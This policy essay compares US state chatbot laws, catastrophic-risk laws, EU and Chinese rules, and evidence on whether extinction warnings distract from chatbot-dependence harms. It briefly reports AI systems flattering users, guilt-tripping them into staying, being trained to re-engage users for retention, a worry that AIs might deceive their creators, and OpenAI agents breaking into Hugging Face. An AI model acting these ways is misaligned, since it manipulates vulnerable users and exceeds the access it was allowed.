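The single-incident test sensibly reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so 800 million chatbot users would include about 72,000 such deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If SB 53 added up separate deaths, developers and prosecutors would argue over which ones the chatbot had contributed to, and every popular chatbot might count as a catastrophic risk.

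Legislators could, however, write a separate test that counts harms that happen one at a time. The US Consumer Product Safety Act already has one, though that test may not suit software. It requires a manufacturer to report a product to regulators if, within a set two-year period, at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model end in settlements or wins for the plaintiffs.

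Other laws would cover parts of the invented case. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can be a "serious incident" even if the AI system led to it only indirectly, and developers of the most capable models must report such incidents. In the US, families could sue, and state attorneys general could accuse the company of misleading its customers. California's chatbot law, SB 243, would require the company to have a plan for users who mention suicide. None of these US rules would directly stop a company from making a million adults dependent.

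### What the state chatbot laws require

The best count of these laws comes from Virginia, where the legislature asked its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to study two chatbot bills instead of passing them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states that year. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws.

New York passed the first such law in 2025 as part of its state budget. It requires companies that run AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California's governor signed the next one, SB 243, two weeks after signing SB 53.

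SB 243 applies to companion chatbots and does the following:

- Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm.
- If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot isn't human and remind them to take a break every three hours.
- The chatbot must not produce sexually explicit material for users the operator knows to be minors.
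- People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The break reminder is the part that deals most directly with compulsive use, but it is weak. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every evening might never see one.

Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after the industry obtained substantial changes, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Seven states, including Colorado, Georgia and Washington, have since modelled bills on it. Most state proposals would also bar chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals and require operators to publish annual safety reports. Some go further than California by restricting unpredictable rewards or manipulative design for minors.

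JCOTS identifies several weaknesses in these laws. The exemptions may be broad enough to exclude mainstream chatbots. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and no technical agency exists to clarify them. Some bills require companies to check users' ages without specifying how, which could lead companies to collect more data about children. Attorneys general usually enforce the laws, but they have few staff and many other consumer problems to handle.

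An early test suggests that legally requiring crisis protocols doesn't guarantee good results. California's rule took effect in January 2026. In October, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. Testers found that the chatbot didn't reliably recommend a hotline or professional to teenagers in crisis. That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because a company can have a protocol that works badly.

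JCOTS wants Virginia to go further than California. It would cover every chatbot that can hold emotional conversations, because it found no useful policy distinction between an "AI companion" and a general chatbot that people use for company. Its options include a break reminder every two hours for adults as well as children, a summary of time spent, and a default version that flatters users less. It would also prohibit designs that make leaving a chat harder than staying, including the guilt-tripping goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.

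### Which laws are stronger

Sixteen states have chatbot laws, compared with three that have laws on catastrophic risk. The chatbot laws also cover many more companies. For example, SB 53's heaviest duties don't apply to a small companion app, no matter how many teenagers use it.

In 2026, US state legislatures passed more laws on attention harms than on catastrophic risks. The number of laws is only a rough measure of how much legislators care, since many states copied SB 243 and some of the resulting laws are short. But it is enough to reject the claim that US regulators in general have ignored attention harms in favour of catastrophes.

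The chatbot laws are also stricter than the catastrophic-risk laws about what a product must do. They require specific behavior, such as displaying a notice or refusing to discuss sex with a child. The catastrophic-risk laws mostly require openness. A large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report incidents, but SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that a model must meet before its release.

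The catastrophic-risk laws give states better ways to find out what companies are doing. Developers have to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California and Illinois have channels for employees to report dangers, and Illinois will have auditors. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office. Most chatbot laws have nothing comparable except annual reports that the companies write themselves.

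Fines for breaking the catastrophic-risk laws are small for the companies they cover. A developer that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold could pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million with less than a day's revenue. The RAISE Act also rules out private lawsuits over violations, while SB 243 allows them. If an operator failed to show the required notices to 10,000 minors, and each sued and proved an injury, it would owe at least $10 million. One of the Virginia bills would have let the state seek up to $50,000 for each day of a violation, which could reach SB 53's maximum in 20 days.

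Neither kind of law generally requires a company to measure dependence before it releases a model. The standard chatbot provisions also do little to stop companies from optimising for engagement among adults. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first, in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Most of these laws would still allow this when the user is an adult.

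### Why legislators focus on children

Ten of the laws states passed in 2026 have special provisions for minors. Most also protect adults in some way, such as by requiring a crisis protocol. The focus on children is clearest in limits on design, which rarely apply to adults. JCOTS found documented harm in both groups and little scientific evidence about minors in particular, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why the laws treat the two groups differently.

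Publicised deaths partly explain why regulators have acted on chatbots. JCOTS describes several high-profile cases of young people who died by suicide after destructive conversations with chatbots. In September 2025, Megan Garcia and other bereaved parents testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Parents can describe what a chatbot said to their child, whereas people who worry about engineered pandemics have no such witnesses. This testimony gives legislators a specific problem to fix, and few politicians want to argue against the parents.

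Children are also easier to protect under the US Constitution. The First Amendment protects "the right to listen" as well as the right to speak, so an adult who wants a flattering companion could argue that the government can't require it to be less flattering. Courts have given states more freedom to protect minors. For instance, in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

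This extra room has limits. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In Garcia's lawsuit, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that it did, and the case later settled before a higher court could rule. JCOTS thinks it is too early to say whether companies will challenge the chatbot laws on these grounds.

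Requirements to show a notice or offer an easy exit seem safer than limits on what a chatbot may say. Even legislators who care mainly about adults therefore have a good reason to target design features, as JCOTS recommends.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress came close to blocking both kinds of state law in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter ban with an exemption for child safety, then withdrew her support because she thought the exemption was too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

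Concern about children therefore helped preserve the states' power to pass laws on catastrophic risk, and SB 53 became law less than three months later. In at least this case, the two causes helped each other instead of competing.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws. The order has an exemption for "child safety protections", and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of it. The exemption only limits which state laws the administration may ask Congress to override, but an executive order can't itself cancel a state law.

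The order gives states a reason to describe AI bills as child protection, which makes it harder to pass rules for dependent adults. It hasn't stopped states from passing laws on catastrophic risk. Illinois passed one, SB 315, seven months later.

As of August 2026, Congress had not passed a chatbot law. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act had passed the House and would require chatbots to offer minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The SAFE BOTs Act has similar requirements and would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which would help fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence. But it would prevent states from legislating on the same matters, so a modest national rule could replace stricter state ones.

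### Investigations, lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

Regulators have also used powers they already had. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test the safety of companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such inquiries collect information and aren't accusations of lawbreaking. This one could still be valuable because the companies have to answer questions about data they rarely share with researchers.

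States have been more aggressive. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand better protection for children. The lawsuits that followed mostly rely on old laws against deception. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Florida sued OpenAI the next month, claiming the company had misled people about ChatGPT's clinical expertise.

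Kentucky's January 2026 lawsuit against Character.AI comes closer to attention harms, accusing the company of using deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. If Kentucky wins, other states could use existing consumer law against engagement optimisation. However, a chatbot's false claim about a medical licence is much easier to prove than addictive design, since a lawyer only has to show the court what the chatbot wrote.

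Under this pressure, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The ban goes much further than SB 243, which would have required only reminders and some limits on content.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that Disney was opening the bidding at $20 million for a licence to the company's technology and hiring many of its staff. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million. The sale still needs court approval. The company says the service will continue and under-18s' accounts won't transfer to the buyer.

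Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard when the company being sued goes bankrupt. A buyer in a sale like this can usually take over the business free of earlier claims, which leaves injured families competing with other creditors for the proceeds. A small company can therefore grow quickly with a harmful design, fail when the lawsuits arrive, and sell the useful parts of its business. Rules that apply before release avoid this problem, but Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test their products for harm to children.

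Lawsuits may deter large companies more than small ones, because large companies have more to lose and are less likely to go bankrupt. OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025, according to JCOTS.

### What government AI institutes cover

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a similar focus on national security.

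Critics could reasonably take these changes as evidence that governments care less about near-term harms, although fraud and child abuse are near-term harms too. The British institute gave bias less priority under its new name, but it continued its research on attention harms by studying how people use chatbots emotionally. JCOTS cites the institute's 2025 finding that around a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the previous year.

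An institute that studies chatbots can't order a company to change one. Its work on dependence will therefore matter mainly if regulators with legal powers, such as consumer agencies, use it.

### European and Chinese rules on addictive design

The EU is considering broader rules than any US state. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would prohibit traders from using online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide revenue for infringements across the EU. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine would be $30 million, 30 times the maximum under SB 53.

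EU consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", which most people would take to mean decisions to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would clarify that continuing to use a service is also such a decision. A companion app that pressures someone to keep talking could then break the law even if that person never pays.

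The proposal would also widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose judgement is impaired by a grave misfortune. Someone who turns to a chatbot after a death in the family might qualify.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers every year, including the value of lost time. That is far more than SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but the threshold covers only property damage from a single incident, so time that millions of people lose separately would not count toward it.

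The main remedy for addictive features is more modest. Users could switch off endless scrolling and similar features, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves too much to users. The objection is strong for compulsive use, because the people who most need to switch a feature off are probably the least likely to do it. JCOTS instead recommends keeping the riskiest features off until a user asks for them.

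A separate proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* from September 2026, would limit under-15s' ability to open accounts on certain social media and video platforms by themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, reports that it would also switch off AI chatbots for minors. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the EU's technology commissioner described a narrower restriction, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which would reduce the risk of emotional dependence.

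Neither proposal can become law until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only a year after it came into force. Europeans who become dependent on a chatbot before then will have to rely on the AI Act's ban on manipulation and on older consumer and privacy laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to fine the company behind Replika €5 million.

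China has moved faster with its rules on human-like chatbots. A draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 treated dependence as a harm in its own right. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user mentioned suicide. A service with a million registered users would need a security assessment even if no deaths had been linked to it.

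In the hypothetical case, such rules would cover both the million dependent users and the 60 deaths. They also require a company to monitor people's emotions, and therefore to infer a great deal from their private conversations. This monitoring could itself do considerable harm in a country where the government can demand access to that information.

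## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from near-term harms

The distraction claim is that warnings about extinction reduce concern for the harms AI already causes. It seems plausible because people can only pay attention to so much. *Nature* made the claim in a June 2023 editorial that, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Two further arguments strengthen the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from near-term harms. In the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Blake Richards and three co-authors pointed out that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp add that longtermists will always put present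 harms second because they value preventing extinction so highly.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the popular version of the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does.

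They judged the distraction claim largely unsupported, though they accepted that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so they are not neutral. Their three questions are still a good way to test the claim.

Warnings of catastrophe could draw public concern, money and talented people, or lawmakers' time away from near-term harms. Each possibility needs to be examined separately, because a person can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but money spent on one isn't available for the other.

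### The criticism of Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe. In December 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner heard him speak at the NeurIPS conference, where Bengio worried that AIs might deceive their creators and that powerful people might use them to influence public opinion. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* that Reisner complained Bengio did not "meaningfully address the burgeoning chatbot mental-health crisis".

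Bengio has discussed that subject elsewhere. In Tweetko's *AI chatbots are not your friends, experts warn*, he says the effect of AI companions on children, especially adolescents, is "raising a lot of eyebrows and attention" among politicians. The report he led, published two months after the conference, also covers companion chatbots and emotional dependence. Omissions from his remarks at one conference are therefore weak evidence that he neglects attention harms.

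The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci criticised the whole field at the same conference. When an audience member objected that researchers already knew about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction, she replied: "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." The shortage of papers on addiction supports her point, but most safety papers at such conferences aren't about extinction either.

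### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about nearer harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the US, the second had 1,500 each from the US and the UK, and the third had 4,800 from the US.

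Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

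Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had planned to test 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance.

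| What participants rated | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause existential harms (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Whether AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How likely immediate harms are (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How big an impact immediate harms would have (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
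| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause an existential disaster. In the first study, they also made people more likely to believe that AI could cause immediate harms, which is the opposite of distraction. Study 3 also asked people to rate AI's capability to cause each kind of harm on a ten-point scale, and neither change was statistically clear after the adjustment. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

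One result supports the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not find the same effect. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The Study 3 figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

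Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, and her description fits the mixed results better. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are bias, misinformation and job losses. They don't mention compulsive use or emotional dependence, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about attention harms. They also finished collecting data four months before Sewell Setzer's death became widely known, when fewer people would have thought of chatbots as dangerous to their users.

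The comparison with the control group measured how people react to a warning, so it also could not show whether warnings of extinction displace other news. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page may drop a story about chatbots, but participants in the experiment did not have to give up another story to read about extinction.

The experiment, in which participants read for a few minutes, also can't show how years of warnings affect a foundation's budget or a parliament's timetable. Participants can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiment leaves open the effects on funding and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented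 harms less visible.

Some people who fear extinction expected the result. They see worry about one danger of AI as adding to worry about others, because learning of a new danger rarely makes a technology's other dangers seem smaller. The first study fits this view. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, praised the paper and said he had been wrong to think that warnings of catastrophe distract from near-term harms. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiment wasn't what persuaded him.

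### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners have tested which AI harms would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the US in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, and at two partner organisations.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. A message scored about zero if participants chose it as most likely and least likely equally often.

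Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about mental health also did badly, which matters more for attention harms. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the theme's average considerably; without it, the average was zero. The theme did better than extinction, but the result gives no reason to think that mental health in general is a good subject for a campaign.

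Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey, so the scores for individual messages should be fairly precise. The scores for themes are less reliable, because three messages are a small sample of everything a campaign could say about mental health. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message about extinction could rank last and still persuade many people to act.

In a separate survey in June 2025, the Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the US, the UK and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% worried about their children becoming friends with an AI and 69% about them having a romantic relationship with one. These figures show widespread concern, but people who tell a pollster they're concerned may not act on it.

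Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the result because it supports the strategy they prefer. They want public pressure for policies against catastrophic risk, including extinction, and they recommend campaigning on nearer harms to create that pressure. They explain the result with psychology, such as people's reluctance to think about death, but admit that they haven't tested these explanations on AI.

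A British experiment agreed about extinction. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reported on 3,467 adults whom it had randomly assigned to read about different AI harms. It then ranked the harms by how willing people were to act, on an index where the top harm scored 100:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
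| Human extinction | 14 |

Social Change Lab also hoped to help AI safety campaigners. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, it promised evidence that they and their funders could use immediately. But it had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, and random assignment makes its comparison stronger than an ordinary poll.

Neither test measured distraction directly, since nobody checked whether a message about extinction made a later message about children less effective. But both surveys found that extinction is the harm least likely to make people act, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern about other harms. On current evidence, warnings of catastrophe don't noticeably reduce the public's concern about near-term harms, though researchers still need to test this for attention harms in particular.

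### Searches, grants and policy since 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for real-world evidence that warnings of extinction distract from near-term harms. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on this work. Such warnings had multiplied that spring, with the pause letter in March and a statement by leading scientists and chief executives in May. If they were a distraction, interest in near-term harms should have fallen afterwards.

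Google searches for most of the topics rose after the warnings. Compared with the months before, searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary) and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation. Several prominent critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

Interest in AI was growing generally, so Grunewald also used a statistical model to separate that growth from the effect of interest in extinction. Ten of the 14 estimated effects were too small to tell apart from zero. Of the other four, two were negative (copyright and AI ethics) and two were positive (the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, and Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises AI hype). The model relies on the unlikely assumption that nothing else, such as a big news story, affected both kinds of search.

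Grants and policy also gave little sign that warnings of catastrophe were drawing concern away from near-term harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers.

Grunewald's own work is closer to catastrophic risk than to near-term harms, and he considered each piece of evidence weak by itself. A few months is also a short time for foundations to change their plans. The indicators have moved since, mostly in the same direction:

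| Indicator | 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Rising interest in AI ethics and algorithmic bias | A surge in searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, while "AI extinction" stayed very low |
| Grants | Ten US foundations promised more than $200 million for near-term harms | Ten US foundations promised $500 million in October 2025 |
| Federal policy | Biden's executive order covered many near-term harms | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
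| State policy | No state had a law on companion chatbots | 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026 |

The revoked order is the exception, but it doesn't support the distraction claim, because a new president who wanted less regulation cancelled federal rules on both kinds of harm.

Grunewald didn't track attention harms, which few people were discussing in 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues collected search data that help fill this gap. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, each time after news of a death. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the Bletchley summit, then rose with the third peak. News about suicides thus seems to have done more than warnings of extinction to make people look up regulation. The data end in September 2025, a year before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called their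 own models dangerous, so they don't cover the public reaction to those statements.

### Whether the money would have gone to attention harms

A trade-off is most plausible for money and talent. Loi and colleagues argue that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources", and they report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They also raise a danger close to an attention harm, writing that emotional manipulation of users by AI can be neglected when research on existential risk takes up much of the money for alignment.

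In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the perceived conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings. That perception is based on the idea that they compete for one fixed pool of attention and resources, but the growth in foundations' pledges suggests that the pool isn't fixed.

Causes can still compete for money when the total grows. Whether worry about extinction took money from work on near-term harms depends on where the $336 million would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy's other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so most of the money would probably have gone to those causes rather than to helping people who can't stop talking to a chatbot.

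If just 1% of the money would otherwise have paid for research on chatbot dependence, that research missed out on about $3.4 million, which is a lot for a subject with so few technical papers. The trade-off is most plausible within an alignment budget, where a funder may have to choose between studying deceptive models and studying lonely users. It is also plausible for the few researchers who know how to retrain a model, since most of those who work on deceptive models could study dependence instead.

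AlgorithmWatch works on near-term harms itself, so it has a stake in where the money goes. It shows that funders spend heavily on alignment, but not that they would otherwise have paid for work on emotional manipulation. Better evidence would be a list of proposals on dependence that safety funders turned down in favour of work on catastrophic risk. Without such evidence, I think concern about catastrophe has likely drawn some money and talent away from work on attention harms, but probably not much.

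### Lawmakers' time

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is the clearest case of competition for politicians' time. Three of its four discussions of risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other meetings and national governments could deal better with harms such as bias. That may be true, but the summit's time was limited and most of it was spent on catastrophic risk.

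Loi and colleagues describe a less visible kind of influence. In 2022 a fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded placed a technology adviser, Max Katz, with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people close to effective altruism had access to an important legislator, but not that Heinrich spent less time on near-term harms as a result.

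State legislatures provide a better test, because they have passed laws on both subjects. New York and California passed the first two chatbot laws in 2025, and in the same year became the first two states with laws on catastrophic AI risk. If the subjects competed for time, these states should have been slow to act on chatbots. Both acted within about a year of the news of Setzer's death, so warnings of extinction could not have delayed them by much.

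This comparison is limited because New York and California have full-time legislatures with large staffs, which can handle two subjects more easily than legislatures that meet for a couple of months a year. A trade-off could still exist in smaller states. But most of the 16 states with chatbot laws have no law on catastrophic risk, so if one subject is crowding out the other there, chatbots are crowding out catastrophic risk.

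Politicians who care about different harms can also help each other. Häggström thinks AI ethicists and safety researchers should join forces against people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Something like this happened in 2025, when concern about children helped defeat a proposed federal ban on state laws addressing both kinds of harm. Narayanan sees many cases where the two sides have benefited from each other, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

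Dozens of members of the European Parliament pressed the European Commission to consider restricting AI companions under the AI Act, which already covers catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Warnings of catastrophe may push attention harms off the agenda of a two-day summit, but there is little sign of this in legislatures, which can take up more than one bill.

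## What a pause on AI would do for users

A pause on AI development is the best-known demand of people who fear catastrophe. What companies had to stop doing would determine whether it also protected people who depend on chatbots. The best-known versions would stop companies from training stronger models but would not restrict the chatbots already on sale.

### The 2023 letter and the reply to it

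The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs didn't agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced systems. More than 31,000 people signed it.

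The letter also called for measures that could benefit users of existing products. It asked developers to make current systems safer and more accurate, and asked governments for new AI regulators, labels on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. It warned about propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control, but not about compulsive use or emotional dependence.

The first source the letter cites is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of its authors objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), writing that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms from these systems". The harms they listed were worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters in *AI experts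 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

They wanted regulation that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected by AI, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

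"None" is too strong, because liability and labelling would help with some of the harms Gebru and colleagues listed, and they said they agreed with the letter about labelling. But they were right about the emphasis, because the only work the letter asked labs to stop was on future models.

Their reply doesn't mention dependence on chatbots either. The closest it comes is a warning that describing software as a mind "lures people into uncritically trusting the outputs of systems like ChatGPT". So the most famous argument about whether a pause neglects present harms was not about attention harms. Still, the reply's main demand, that builders be held accountable for their products, would have done more for a dependent user than the pause. Bereaved families later made much the same demand in court.

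### Three kinds of pause

A pause can stop companies from training stronger models, releasing a type of product, or serving a group of people such as children. Each kind of pause would differently affect, for example, a woman who talks to a companion app for three hours every night and has stopped seeing her friends.

| What companies must stop | What happens to her | What happens to people who haven't started | Easiest way round it |
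|---|---|---|---|
| Training stronger models | She keeps the same chatbot | They can still sign up | Retrain an existing model to please users more |
| Releasing new companion apps | She keeps the same chatbot | They can join an older app | Add companion features to a general chatbot |
| Offering companion apps at all | She loses it, perhaps overnight | They can't start | Users move to a general chatbot |
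| Serving children | Nothing, because she is an adult | Children can't start | Children give a false age |

A training pause wouldn't directly help users who get attached to chatbots, because people don't need the most powerful models to become attached. Users of the chatbot Replika grieved over the loss of erotic role-play in February 2023, the month before GPT-4 came out.

Companies could also keep adjusting their existing models. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 came from a change in how it rewarded an existing model, so a pause like the one in the letter probably wouldn't have prevented it. A company also doesn't need a more powerful model to give its chatbot an engaging voice, which was enough to increase use in the four-week ChatGPT trial. A ban on all training would stop such changes, but it would also stop companies from training their chatbots to flatter people less.

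A long training pause might make things worse for users. If companies can't attract customers with a cleverer model, they will compete on price, features and how much people like talking to the chatbot. Six months is too short to rebuild a business around engagement, but the campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a pause that would last until people knew how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. For years, investors who had paid for expensive models could then earn more only by selling more of the same product. On the other hand, engineers with no new model to build would have more time to fix the old ones, as the 2023 letter called for. Both predictions are based on reasoning about incentives, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

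A recent case suggests that a company can slow some of its research while it expands what it sells to consumers. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 29 September, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent in everyday life, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies plan launches like this long in advance, so the pause probably didn't cause it.

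The better argument that a training pause would help users is that it would give regulators time. This argument is also an inference, and the timing of the pause proposed in 2023 weakens it. A six-month pause that began in March 2023 would have ended that September, more than a year before Sewell Setzer's death became widely known and about two years before California passed its chatbot law. Legislators would have had no chatbot bills to work on during the pause.

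A pause that began now would be more useful than an earlier one, since 16 states already have chatbot laws to improve. Researchers could also follow users for a year with less risk that the company would replace the chatbot halfway through. But the company would have to leave the product unchanged, which a training pause doesn't require.

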